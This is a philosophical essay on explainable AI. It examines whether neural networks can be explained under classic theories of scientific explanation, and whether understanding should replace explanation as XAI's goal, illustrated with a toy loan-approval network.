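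The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by describing, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce it. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, by describing ribosomes, messenger RNA and the steps by which they bind and move. The classifier is also a mechanism, despite its complexity. Its entities are its units and layers, and their activity is signalling. The description could continue down to the chip's circuits, but scientists usually stop at a level that researchers in their field consider unproblematic, and Erasmus and colleagues stop at the units.

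They offer these as sketches and do not write out a derivation. The loan model from the first section is small enough to do it. These are the premises that explain why it refused Ben:

L1. For any applicant, h1 = max(0, 1·x − 1·y + 0)

L2. For any applicant, h2 = max(0, 1·x − 1·y − 3)

L3. For any applicant, score = 1·h1 − 2·h2

L4. The model approves an applicant if the score is at least 2, and otherwise refuses

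C. Ben has x = 9 and y = 4

The deduction takes four steps:

h1 = max(0, 9 − 4 + 0) = 5

h2 = max(0, 9 − 4 − 3) = 2

score = 5 − 2·2 = 1

1 is less than 2, so the model refuses Ben.

Every number in the model appears in the premises, and the refusal follows from them alone. L1 could be split into two premises, one setting h1 to the gap when income exceeds debt and the other setting it to zero otherwise. The deduction would be longer but still valid. A model with a thousand hidden units would need a thousand premises like L1 and L2, and its output would still follow by deduction however many more units were added. A ResNet-18 does about 1.8 billion multiplications on a small image. A person doing one per second without sleeping would need about 57 years to follow a single output, but the deduction would still count as an explanation by the deductive-nomological standard.

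### Turning an explanation into one that people can follow

Erasmus and colleagues do not think a radiologist should read that derivation. They conclude that complexity threatens understanding but not explanation. They rely on the accounts of de Regt, Strevens and Khalifa, in which understanding requires both an explanation and something of the person who understands. It follows that understanding something requires being able to explain it, but that people can explain things they do not understand, and that an explanation may suit the engineer who built a network and be useless to a patient.

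Erasmus and colleagues propose interpretation as the remedy, which starts from one explanation and produces a more understandable one. They sort interpretations in three ways, and the loan model can illustrate all three.

A partial interpretation explains the same thing in a different way. For example, Ben's refusal also follows from the rule that the model approves only gaps between 2 and 4, which shortens the deduction to a single step. A total interpretation changes both the explanation and what is being explained. Suppose an explanation says that a variable v affects how the mammogram classifier sorts images, and someone finds out that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. They can then explain why white tissue affects the sorting, which is different and more useful to know.

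Erasmus and colleagues also distinguish local from global interpretations by comparing them. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. They imagine a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. For positive inputs, the output equals the input, which is a simpler rule that explains fewer cases. In the loan model, "the score is 6 minus the gap" explains the score of every applicant with a gap of 3 or more, including Ben, and fails for everyone else.

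Lastly, an interpretation may approximate the original model or be isomorphic to it, meaning it has the same structure in a more familiar form. The rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" approximates the loan model, while the rule with both limits reproduces its decisions exactly. Erasmus and colleagues admit that approximation brings back a trade-off. A decision tree can approximate a network as closely as one likes, but trees that match useful networks tend to be very large and may be no easier to follow than the networks. Understanding one form also doesn't guarantee understanding an equivalent one, just as a person can understand a sentence in English and not its translation.

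They leave one difficulty unresolved. They hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, but the rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" implies that Ben got his loan. By their standard, the rule therefore cannot explain why he did not get it. They would have to say that it explains how a similar model behaves, and that this may help someone understand the original.

### Whether complexity counts against unification

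Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts all four results but notes that Erasmus and colleagues left out an influential account, Philip Kitcher's unificationism. On this account, scientists explain by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. Newton's laws provide patterns whose blanks take masses, positions and velocities, and physicists use them to derive the motions of planets, cannonballs and tides. A set of patterns unifies better the more kinds of conclusion it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more tightly it restricts what may go in the blanks.

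On this account, a more complex explanans does make an explanation worse. Prasetya applies the three criteria to the mammogram classifier. It does well on tightness, because the blanks take only pixel values. But all its conclusions are about breast tissue, and its premises include every weight. One could join all the weights into a single premise, but Prasetya dismisses this as gerrymandering. He concludes that networks are explainable in the four senses that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but not in the unificationist sense.

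In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) agree that one should ask in what sense a network is explainable, and add that this is true of every phenomenon. They deny that the unificationist account is an exception to their thesis. They say that a derivation belonging to a less unifying set of patterns is a less impressive explanation, but still an explanation. Kitcher himself held that all explanations are in a sense deductive, and Prasetya grants that complexity does not undermine a deduction.

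The reply makes Kitcher's account more permissive than he intended. He counted a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set that unifies our beliefs *best*, and he needed this condition to exclude bad derivations. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt, and someone derives that it will dissolve from the premise that all hexed salt dissolves in water. The premise is true and the deduction valid, but the spell is irrelevant to why the salt dissolves. Kitcher could exclude this derivation because it does not belong to the best set, but he would lose that reason if belonging to some set that unifies to some degree were enough. Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevant additions about hexing make an explanation worse but still leave it an explanation. So Prasetya is right about Kitcher's account as it stands, though he acknowledges that philosophers have raised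 serious objections to it.

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of theories rather than of single explanations, and that AI research already has some unification. The ResNet-18 design can sort images into over a thousand categories, and decision trees can approximate many different networks. These are good reasons to call the study of networks partly unified. They don't answer Prasetya's complaint, though, because the derivation for any one mammogram is just as long.

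Freeborn argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that both sides wrongly treat all networks alike. He discusses experiments in which researchers trained a small network to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. At first the network only memorised the pairs in its training data and did no better than chance on others. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs suddenly rose to nearly perfect. Researchers analysed its internal workings and found that it now added by combining rotations. This single method gives the right answer for every pair, whereas on a twelve-hour clock a network would otherwise have to memorise 144 separate answers.

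The switch happened because the training penalised large weights, which favours simple solutions, and because clock arithmetic follows a simple rule. Freeborn argues that without such conditions, networks tend to learn separate partial solutions that each fit some of the data. For example, large language models that learn arithmetic as a by-product of their training seem to rely on a collection of heuristics, such as neurons that respond when a number falls in a certain range.

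If this is right, the number of weights is a poor guide to whether a unifying explanation exists, since the clock network has many weights and a short explanation. Prasetya's conclusion would then hold for many networks, perhaps most, but not because of their size. However, Freeborn's case is one deliberately tidy example, which he uses to show the difference clearly, not as a typical network.

### Whether weights are laws, and whether networks have causes

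In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects the indefeasibility thesis and all four applications. He says the claim that networks are explainable is trivial if an explanation is just whatever produced an output, and false if it is a true description of what produced the output, because often nobody can supply one. Erasmus and colleagues had already given up the first reading, so his objection depends on whether he can show that the claim is false on the second.

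He first objects that a description of a network contains no laws. Hempel said that a law must be general, and that a finite list of facts about particular things is not a law, even when summarised. For Páez, a description of a trained network is such a list, since it states the value of each weight. The network is custom-made for one task, and its input features need not correspond to any natural kind.

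The objection is half right. L2 holds for any income and any debt, including ones nobody has ever submitted, so it is not a finite list of facts about applicants. We can also use it to work out what would have happened in other cases. With an income of 7, for example, Ben would have had a gap of 3, and the model would have approved him. Accidental generalisations don't support such conclusions. Hempel's followers like the example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald, which gives nobody a reason to think that joining the board would make them bald. But L2 is about one particular model, and Hempel did not want laws to mention particular things.

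A defender of Erasmus and colleagues could repair the derivation by treating the weights as particular facts, like Ben's income and debt, instead of as part of the laws. The general premise would be that any working computer that runs a network of this design with certain weights and inputs produces a certain output. That premise mentions no particular thing, but it is much closer to engineering than to physics, and a strict reader of Hempel may still not call it a law. However, few explanations in medicine or biology would meet that standard either.

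Páez also objects that the four accounts explain single facts, so they cannot cover global explanations, which explain the whole model. A model has infinitely many possible inputs and outputs, he says, which makes it more like a law than an event, and Hempel admitted that he could not say how to explain laws. This is a real gap in Erasmus and colleagues' case, but Páez's argument is hard to reconcile with his other claim that there is nothing general about a trained model.

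The inductive-statistical application is the weakest of the four sketches, and Páez's criticism of it is harder to answer. Hempel used the inductive-statistical account to explain individual events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a rate of accuracy, and they do not say how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. If we use the account to explain a single output instead, we can say only that the classifier called this tissue dense because the classifier is reliable and the tissue is dense. As Páez points out, this tells us nothing about how the network reached its answer.

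Against the two causal accounts, Páez argues that talk of causes in a network is only an analogy, because units pass each other numbers, and numbers are not physical things that can act on one another. The computer's circuits do contain real causes, but each run of the program may use different physical parts, and nobody could match what happens in the circuits to the calculations in the hidden layers.

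Whether this succeeds depends on the account. Salmon thought a causal process was something physical that could carry a mark through space and time. It is not clear that the variable h2 qualifies, and an explanation in terms of electrons would leave out the weights. The new mechanists also think of entities as physical, but they allow mechanisms at many levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels and also treat it as one step in a larger mechanism, and that neither level is the only real one. Different runs of a network use different transistors, but this is no more of a problem than different heartbeats moving different blood.

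Researchers also find out what the parts of a network do by intervening on them. They switch a part off, or replace its activity with activity from another input, and see how the output changes. If an engineer at the lender fixed h2 at zero, Ben's score would rise from 1 to 5 and he would get his loan. Since manipulating h2 would change the lending decision, it is hard to see why h2 should count as a cause only by analogy.

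James Woodward's account, on which an explanation shows how the outcome would change under interventions, fits this practice best. Erasmus and colleagues leave it out of their four because they think it makes whether something counts as an explanation depend partly on how deep or satisfying it is, and Páez is right to find the omission strange. But Woodward published his account in 2003, so if it covers networks, an existing theory of explanation covers them.

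### Whether anyone can know the weights

Páez raises an objection that would defeat every weight-by-weight explanation. He says nobody can check whether a description of a network's weights is true, because nobody has direct access to its hidden layers. He supports this with the problem of identifiability. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in a standard textbook, call a model identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its weights. Deep networks are usually not identifiable, because many settings produce equivalent models. Páez infers that nobody can tell which of these models generated a given output, and that the true description will always be inaccessible.

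The loan model is not identifiable either. Suppose another lender uses these formulas:

h2 = max(0, 2x − 2y − 6)

score = h1 − 1·h2

The unit h2 is now twice as large and counts half as much. For Ben it equals 4, and his score is 5 − 4 = 1, as before. Both models give every possible applicant the same score, so we couldn't tell them apart from any number of past applications. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes how rescaling units this way, or reordering the units in a layer, leaves the output of such networks unchanged.

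But the second lender can open the file and read that the weights into h2 are 2, −2 and −6. Identifiability concerns what the training data determine, not what someone can find out by looking. Anyone who holds the weights can also feed in Ben's figures, follow the arithmetic, and check that it ends in a refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make almost the opposite point to Páez in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper on the research that looks for the internal steps by which a network computes its outputs. They compare researchers who study a network to a physicist who could see and manipulate every atom at will. Those researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still do not understand the network.

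Páez's worry does apply to people without the file, such as Ben or a hospital that rents a model over the internet, though their position is not always hopeless. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, prove that under certain conditions a network's outputs determine all its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) surveys methods that reconstruct an unknown network by sending it inputs and locating the points where its units switch on. With the loan model, these methods would find that the score changes direction at gaps of 0 and 3. Some networks have other equivalents, beyond reordering and rescaling, that these methods cannot tell apart, and a plain ReLU network is much simpler than a large commercial model. Still,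 rescaling and reordering would hardly matter to Ben, because both lenders would give the same explanation for his refusal in different units.

Identifiability causes more trouble when people try to replace the full derivation with a shorter one, even though they can read every weight. Mechanistic interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that reproduces some behaviour, and then try to say what algorithm it carries out. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds that researchers can get a substantially different circuit just by swapping their examples of a concept for equivalent ones.

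This partly supports Erasmus and colleagues, because the trouble does begin when people want an explanation they can follow. But it also makes interpretation harder than they suggest. If one full explanation can be shortened into several that contradict each other, being easier to understand is not enough reason to choose any of them. Williams and colleagues advise researchers to divide up a network in whatever way suits their purpose, rather than look for a single correct way. That is good advice when two explanations differ only in how much detail they give, but it does not help when they contradict each other about which steps the network carries out.

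### Whether networks are random

A deduction from laws needs a deterministic system, and Páez seems to contradict himself about whether networks are deterministic. When he discusses the deductive account, he says that deterministic laws from inputs to outputs are impossible to conceive for deep networks, and that the same inputs may not always lead to the same prediction. A few pages later, arguing against the statistical account, he says that a trained model does not behave randomly. Together, these claims would rule out both accounts, but they cannot both be true of the same thing.

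He appears to conflate three things, none of which makes a trained network random. No type of input guarantees a *correct* output, but that concerns accuracy. Training the same design twice can produce two different models. A method like LIME, which samples at random, can give different explanations of the same output. Once its weights are fixed, a network gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, and this is true of both the loan model and the mammogram classifier.

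Ayonrinde and Jaburi show where chance enters a language model. The network deterministically turns a text into a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word. A separate program then picks one, often by a random draw. Suppose the network gives "dense" a probability of 0.7 and "fatty" 0.3, and the draw produces "fatty". One can deduce the probabilities from the weights, but "fatty" came up by chance. Hempel would have said that nothing explains this result, since he required the premises to make the event highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues would say that it has an explanation, though not a successful one. Here their thesis depends on reading the inductive-statistical account more generously than Hempel did.

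### What mechanistic interpretability takes from philosophy

If existing theories of explanation cover neural networks, researchers should be able to use them to judge explanations of networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to do this in two papers. In the first they define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability by four conditions:

- it concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it;
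- it refers to things that really exist in the network;
- it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output;
- it makes predictions that could turn out false.

The reference to real things and the chain of causes come largely from Salmon and later writers on causal explanation, and the last condition comes from Karl Popper.

They also require an explanation to be faithful to the network's internal steps, not only to its outputs. The rule "approve gaps between 2 and 4" agrees with the loan model on every applicant. But it is unfaithful to the steps, because the model computes h1 and h2 and combines them, and never compares the gap with 4. Measures of fidelity that count matching outputs cannot detect this.

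They agree with Erasmus and colleagues on the main point. They say that every network has what they call a straightforward explanation of each output, a complete record of the calculation. This record is a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. The derivation of Ben's refusal is a small example. But they think such explanations are usually not good ones, because a complete record is neither concise nor illuminating.

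The second paper, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *Evaluating Explanations*, asks how to choose between rival explanations. They mention two research teams whose explanations of the same network both looked valid and contradicted each other. To settle such cases they collect virtues from four traditions: Bayesian probability, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and Hempel's demand for laws. They give most of the virtues a formula. One is co-explanation, which measures how far an explanation E connects observations x₁ to xₙ instead of accounting for each separately:

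co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) ÷ (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose we know only that the loan model gives Ana and another applicant the same decision because their gaps are equal, and have no idea what that decision is. The probability that it refuses each of them is then 1/2. The probability that it refuses both is also 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if the decisions were independent. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so this explanation gains one bit by connecting the two cases. An explanation that treated them separately would gain none.

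To test whether an explanation is hard to vary, they subtract its complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, then ask whether any small change would raise this score. If one would, the explanation has an unnecessary part or lacks a useful one. The hexed salt explanation fails this test because deleting the spell makes it simpler without making the data less probable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then rate researchers' methods. Circuits do well on accuracy and on causes but badly on unification, because researchers mostly study them one at a time and there are few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. They compare researchers who list a network's features to a biologist who names every species of beetle without learning how any evolved. Páez's complaint about laws seems partly justified here. The weights of a single network may serve as law-like premises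 about that network, but a science of networks would need principles that hold for many.

They prefer a method called the compact proof. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy, then measure how high that guarantee is and how much calculation the proof takes. Suppose incomes and debts are whole numbers from 0 to 99. One could prove what the loan model does by running it on all 10,000 combinations. Someone who sees that only the gap between income and debt matters needs to check just 199 cases, one for each gap from −99 to 99. Someone who also sees that the score rises to a peak and then falls need only find the two gaps at which it crosses 2. Each insight shortens the proof, which gives an objective test of how much an explanation contributes. Nobody yet knows how to make such proofs informative for much larger networks.

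This work supports the strategy of Erasmus and colleagues by showing that researchers can make good use of old ideas about explanation and by confirming that a complete explanation of any output exists in principle. It does not support the claim that existing theories are enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several traditions because no single one is enough to decide which of two valid explanations to prefer, and they add ideas of their own, such as faithfulness to internal steps. They also say that the field has no settled measure of simplicity, though simplicity is among the virtues they care about most. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that these are standards for *good* explanations, and that they claimed only that networks have explanations. That is true, but their thesis then leaves out most of what researchers need to know.

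Their proposal also assumes, without showing it, that there is an understandable explanation to find. Otherwise, interpretation could not turn an explanation that nobody understands into one that people do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism, and present it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true. In its weaker form, it says that people could understand most of the important behaviour of such networks, given good enough explanations.

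## The view that understanding should replace explanation as the goal

Páez does not share this optimism about opaque models. In 2019 he proposed that XAI researchers stop looking for explanations of such models and work out what it takes for a person to understand one. Researchers already said they wanted to make models understandable, but he argued that they lacked a well-defined goal because they had not said what it is to understand a model. He wanted an account of this that drew on psychology as well as philosophy.

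### Three reasons for the change

This proposal conflicts with Khalifa's thesis that everything important about understanding can be described in terms of explanation. If the thesis is right, understanding a model just means having an adequate explanation of it, and XAI needs no second goal. Páez leaves open whether Khalifa is right about science, but gives three reasons why the thesis does not apply to machine learning.

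One reason to replace explanation with understanding is that explanations have to be true, whereas people understand many things through representations that are partly false. Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decision, although one can truthfully describe the model's overall design and purpose. But anyone who has the model's weights can give a true explanation of its decision, though not one short enough for people to follow. That is still a good reason to look for simplifications, but Erasmus and colleagues give the same reason and keep explanation as the goal.

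Páez also points out that the people who use these models differ from scientists. A novice in physics can become an expert and eventually master the field's best explanations. Nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist to use a model, so an explanation that satisfies the model's developers may never be useful to its users. He repeats a complaint by Tim Miller and colleagues that AI researchers build explanatory tools for themselves, a situation they called "the inmates running the asylum". The argument about users seems to me the best of the three reasons, though defenders of explanation can accept it too by choosing explanations that suit their audience.

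His remaining reason concerns trust. Several writers had claimed that people need an explanation of a decision before they can trust it. Páez replies that an accurate model and a clear explanation may still not be enough. Trusting an output means accepting it and acting on it, and whether someone does so depends on their goals, their resources and how much risk they will bear. He is right, but understanding may not be enough either. A patient who understood a model perfectly might still refuse to risk her health on it. The argument is a reason not to promise that XAI will produce trust, but it gives no reason to prefer understanding to explanation.

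### Paths that avoid explanation

If understanding is to replace explanation, people must be able to reach it by means other than explanation. Páez lists several that work outside AI and finds similar methods in XAI.

| Path | Example outside AI | Similar method in XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | moving a lever and watching the rest of a machine | changing an input and watching the output, as LIME does |
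| Analogy | Darwin's comparison of natural selection with the breeding of domestic animals | showing a doctor the most similar cases in the training data |
| Examples | worked proofs in a logic textbook | prototypes of a class |
| Maps and diagrams | an underground map | charts of the features that influenced a decision |
| Idealized models | an economist's model of inflation that cannot be literally true | surrogates, such as decision trees |

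Showing similar cases appeals to doctors, who often justify a treatment by citing case studies, but it assumes that similar inputs get similar outputs. The loan model doesn't meet this assumption, since it approves an applicant with £40,000 to spare and refuses one with £41,000. Some systems also generate sentences that state the main reasons for a decision. Páez says that these come closest to everyday explanations but can sound plausible without being true. Upol Ehsan and colleagues suggest that such sentences can be rationalizations, like the reasons people make up when pressed to explain their own behaviour.

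Much of the list comes from Lipton, whose argument supports less than Páez needs. Lipton argued that a person can understand something without stating an explanation of it, but not that a person can understand it by means of something false. Someone who moves a lever learns something true about what the lever does. Manipulation, analogy and examples therefore give no reason to relax the requirement of truth, and relaxing it was Páez's main motive for giving up explanation. Maps and idealized models are better support, because both distort what they represent. But Páez insists that even an underground map must show the right lines, stations and interchanges.

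He also uses "explanation" narrowly, in the sense given by traditional accounts in the philosophy of science. On Woodward's account, a person who learns how the output would change if an input changed has learned something explanatory. By that standard, LIME offers an explanation, though perhaps a poor one.

Páez puts most weight on surrogate models. He asks that they be as faithful as possible to the original model, that they disclose their limits, and that their intended users can follow them in the time available. Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter had compared surrogates to scientific models, and concluded that XAI should not concentrate on them because surrogates differ so much from the explanations people give one another. Páez accepts the comparison but argues that it counts in favour of surrogates, because scientific models do help people understand the world.

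### The case against functional understanding

One reason to aim for functional understanding is that people can learn how a model's outputs vary with its inputs without examining its internals. Another is that, according to psychological evidence Páez cites, people favour functional reasoning and find it less demanding than reasoning about mechanisms. He nevertheless thinks that aiming for functional understanding largely gives up on explaining why a model does what it does. He accepts it for film and book recommendations, where looking for mechanisms isn't worth the trouble, but rejects it elsewhere on three grounds.

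The data may change after deployment. Suppose a clerk at the lender has only dealt with applicants whose gap between income and debt was 4 or less. Among them, a larger gap never hurt an applicant's chances, so the clerk concludes that it never will. The lender then opens a branch in a wealthier town, where the model refuses every applicant with a gap above 4. A colleague who had looked at h2 would have predicted this.

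But knowing how a model works protects people only against some changes. If a recession breaks the link between income and repayment, the colleague will still know what the model does but will have no warning that its decisions have become bad. Functional methods can also provide warnings. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flawed text classifier without examining its internal workings.

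Páez also argues that designers tend to fit functional explanations to what users expect, which makes the explanations prone to oversimplification and bias. This danger is real, but it applies equally to surrogate models, whose designers also have to decide what to leave out.

His last reason is accountability. When a model makes a harmful decision, he says, nobody can settle who is to blame if all they know is how accurate the model has been. That is true, but functional understanding includes more than a record of accuracy. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, takes a case from Kevin Baum and colleagues in which an automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If an XAI method had shown someone in the human resources department which factors led to the ranking, that person could be responsible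 for acting on the ranking. One can find out whether April's race affected her ranking by changing that input and seeing whether the ranking changes, without knowing about the hidden layers.

Páez originally rejected functional understanding because it leaves the black box untouched, but most of the surrogates he recommends also leave it untouched. Bastani and colleagues, for example, grew their decision tree from a random forest's predictions, not from its inner structure. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez says that simple surrogates contain no information about a model's algorithm, only about what it computes. The understanding they give is therefore functional in this report's terms. They are more general than LIME, because one tree covers every patient while LIME covers one patient at a time. That is a good reason to prefer them, but it is not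 the one he gave in 2019.

### Understanding as success in use

In the constructive half of *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez asks what researchers should do if no existing theory of explanation fits machine learning. They could stipulate a meaning for "explanation", which he thinks arbitrary. They could allow explanations to be false, as pragmatic theories do, but he finds that these theories often describe how we use the word but not how we should use it. Or they could give up on a single meaning and unite the field around the aim of providing understanding. He chooses this last option and suggests the name "understandable AI". He says it then becomes "largely irrelevant" whether the various methods are called explanations.

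Páez also gives a more definite account of understanding than he did in 2019. Philosophers often say that a person who understands something "grasps" how its parts connect, and critics reply that no one can observe grasping. Páez answers that people show it by succeeding at tasks such as saying what the system would do in other cases, building a simplified model of it, repairing it, profiting from it or gaming it. Suppose that Ben realises that the loan model turns away people with more than £40,000 to spare, and borrows £10,000 from somebody else before he applies again. His gap falls from 5 to 4, his score rises from 1 to 2, and he gets the loan. By this standard, Ben understands the model rather well.

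Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people act rather than merely understand. Páez treats successful action as a sign of understanding, but he still prefers surrogates to their method. Small changes to an input can produce very different counterfactuals, and there is no principled way to measure which alternative is closest. Researchers also seldom test counterfactuals on lay users, and some of the tests he cites favour general rules. His deeper objection is that a counterfactual shows people how to change an output but not why it changes. Ben may learn that he would have got the loan with an income £10,000 lower, yet not know that the model has an upper income limit. With a decision tree, he could find that limit by following the branches his own application did not take.

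The complaint about instability applies to surrogates too. In the paper on toy surrogates, Páez acknowledges that a small change in the training data can alter a split near the top of a decision tree, and therefore everything below it. He also accepts that many surrogates may be equally accurate, so a user who understands a model through one tree might have been given a quite different one. His argument about generality is stronger because it does not depend on surrogates being more stable.

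Páez's examples also support using a simple model in place of an opaque one, which is not what he recommends. One example is a checklist by Jongbin Jung and colleagues for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using only a defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, it did as well on a dataset of 165,000 cases as random forests that used 64 features. If a two-item checklist does as well as the forest, a court could use the checklist and would then have no opaque model to understand. Another example is a short list of if-then rules by Benjamin Letham and colleagues that predicts strokes about as well as a more opaque model. Páez calls both surrogates, but their inventors fitted them directly to data about defendants and patients, not to the outputs of an opaque model. Of his three main examples, only the diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues imitates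 another model.

### What "causal enough" asks for

Someone who wants to change a decision needs to know what causes what. Páez admits that developers seldom know the full causal structure behind the data, so he adapts a phrase of Elgin's and asks only that a surrogate model be "causal enough" for its users. A scientist may need a detailed account of the causes, but in other contexts a small decision tree with few variables might do, even if it includes some spurious correlations.

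A surrogate can show which inputs affect the model's output, but not how those inputs affect one another in the world or whether they affect the outcome the model predicts. In the paper on toy surrogates, Páez conflates the two when he suggests that patients could use the diabetes tree to change their habits, because lower cholesterol combined with less smoking makes the model more likely to classify them as low risk. A patient wants to avoid diabetes, and a change that improves her classification might do nothing for her health. Páez grants that surrogates do not supply this causal knowledge, and says that they point to correlations that researchers can then investigate. That is a reasonable use for them, but it means that a surrogate on its own does not provide enough causal knowledge for the patients he thinks would benefit most.

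### What de Regt, and Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, support

Páez takes the idea of understanding as success from two existing accounts, and each supports only part of his position.

Páez takes from de Regt the idea that understanding is a skill whose standards vary with context. De Regt (2015), writing on idealized models, also supports him about truth. The article identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, and makes intelligibility, not truth, the crucial condition. But the criterion in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* still requires an explanation of the phenomenon. If we apply the criterion to the loan model, the surrogate takes the place of the intelligible theory, and the user understands a decision by explaining it with the surrogate's help. Páez passed over this option of keeping explanations and allowing them to be false. The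 criterion also requires explanations to agree with what people observe. The rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" does not agree with Ben's refusal, so it cannot help anyone understand that refusal, even on an account that does not require truth.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski keep both explanation and truth. They allow a model to rest on false assumptions, but the inferences people draw from it must be correct. Páez acknowledges their commitment to truth but thinks it is mistaken. He argues that many claims about what would have happened are impossible to check and rest on theories that nobody can fully confirm.

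That may be a fair point about economics or climate science, but what-if answers about a machine-learning model are among the easiest to check. To find out what the loan model would have decided if Ben's debt had been 5, we enter 9 and 5 and read the result. So their account can stand as it is. A person understands the model to the extent that their what-if answers about it are correct. Someone who relies on the rule "approve if the gap is at least 2" therefore understands it for gaps up to 4 and misunderstands it for larger gaps. This gives Páez degrees of understanding, a way to test understanding and a role for simplified models, without requiring us to excuse any falsehood.

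Verreault-Julien (2021), however, argues against Kuorikoski and Ylikoski in *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation* that the ability to make explanatory what-if inferences is not a sufficient guide to whether a model represents its target accurately. For instance, the rule "approve gaps between 2 and 4" reproduces the loan model's decisions but not the steps it takes to reach them. Páez can accept this because he requires surrogates only to share the functions that interest their users, but it is a problem for researchers who want to know what happens inside a network.

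### Whether "understanding" is a clearer target

Páez complained in 2019 that the word "explanation" has no definite meaning if it covers whatever makes a model better understood. The same objection could apply to a goal defined as whatever produces understanding. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) call understanding "an elusive concept that is difficult to target", and they too propose tying it to human abilities.

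Defining understanding in terms of abilities helps, because a person can fail a test of them. But success in using a model is not quite the right criterion. Suppose the lender puts a form online that runs the loan model on any figures Ben enters. He can now answer every what-if question about its decisions and find a way to get his loan. If success in use were enough for understanding, he would understand the model completely, and anyone with similar access to a neural network would understand it completely, however opaque it was.

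Páez would not accept this. He says that people who tinker with inputs collect only piecemeal correlations, and that genuine counterfactual reasoning needs some knowledge of how the system works as a whole. So success has to come from a grasp of how the parts fit together, which is circular because he hoped to explain grasp in terms of success. One could avoid the circle by specifying which aids a person may use in the test. For example, Ben might have to predict the model's decisions without the form. But then whoever sets the test has to decide what counts as help, and Páez's account gives no general guidance about that.

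### Whether the change is only verbal

Erasmus and colleagues say that networks are explainable but hard to understand, and they recommend a simpler version, which may be only an approximation. Páez says that networks are not explainable, but he also recommends a simpler model that helps people understand. In practice, both recommendations would probably give a lender the same decision tree.

The practice of XAI researchers also suggests that the disagreement may be about words. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which presents a method for adding text to SHAP's feature scores, cites Salmon, Strevens and Khalifa and treats understanding as inseparable from explanation. Yet Páez would endorse its purpose, which is to make the scores understandable to users. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) uses "explanatory" to mean roughly what Páez calls "understandable". It applies the term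 "explanatory AI" to systems that help people understand, such as one that a loan officer might use to explain decisions to applicants, while relying on ordinary XAI to satisfy regulators.

Two disagreements remain that are not about terminology. One is whether anyone can give a true explanation of a network's output. If no one can, researchers who study the network's internal steps to find such an explanation are wasting their time. Páez's argument that no one can fails for anyone who has the weights, so it gives no reason to abandon that research.

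Páez also disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues about what makes a simplification wrong. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, and a surrogate based on income reproduces 95% of its decisions, since poorer people tend to live in certain areas. Páez accepts that a surrogate may use different features from the model it imitates. Applicants who rely on this one will usually predict the result correctly, so it serves them well by the standard of use. By the standard of Erasmus and colleagues, it gives a false explanation of why the model refused them. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs the true explanation. Páez could reply that she needs a different surrogate for her purpose, but that surrogate would be better for her because it is right about the postcode.

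### Whose understanding counts

For Páez, how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it and for what. The paper on toy surrogates applies a list of six roles, taken from Richard Tomsett and colleagues, to the diabetes model. The model's creators want to debug and improve it. Operators enter patients' details and want to know that they are entering the right ones. Executors, usually doctors, act on the output, and examiners check the system for safety and unlawful criteria. Patients want to know how to lower their risk. The sixth role belongs to the people whose records trained the model, who do not use it.

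But this provides no common standard. If one surrogate suits doctors and another suits examiners, neither group can say that its surrogate gives a better understanding of the model, only that it better serves that group's purpose. And when a method fails with its intended users, its inventors can always look for others it would suit.

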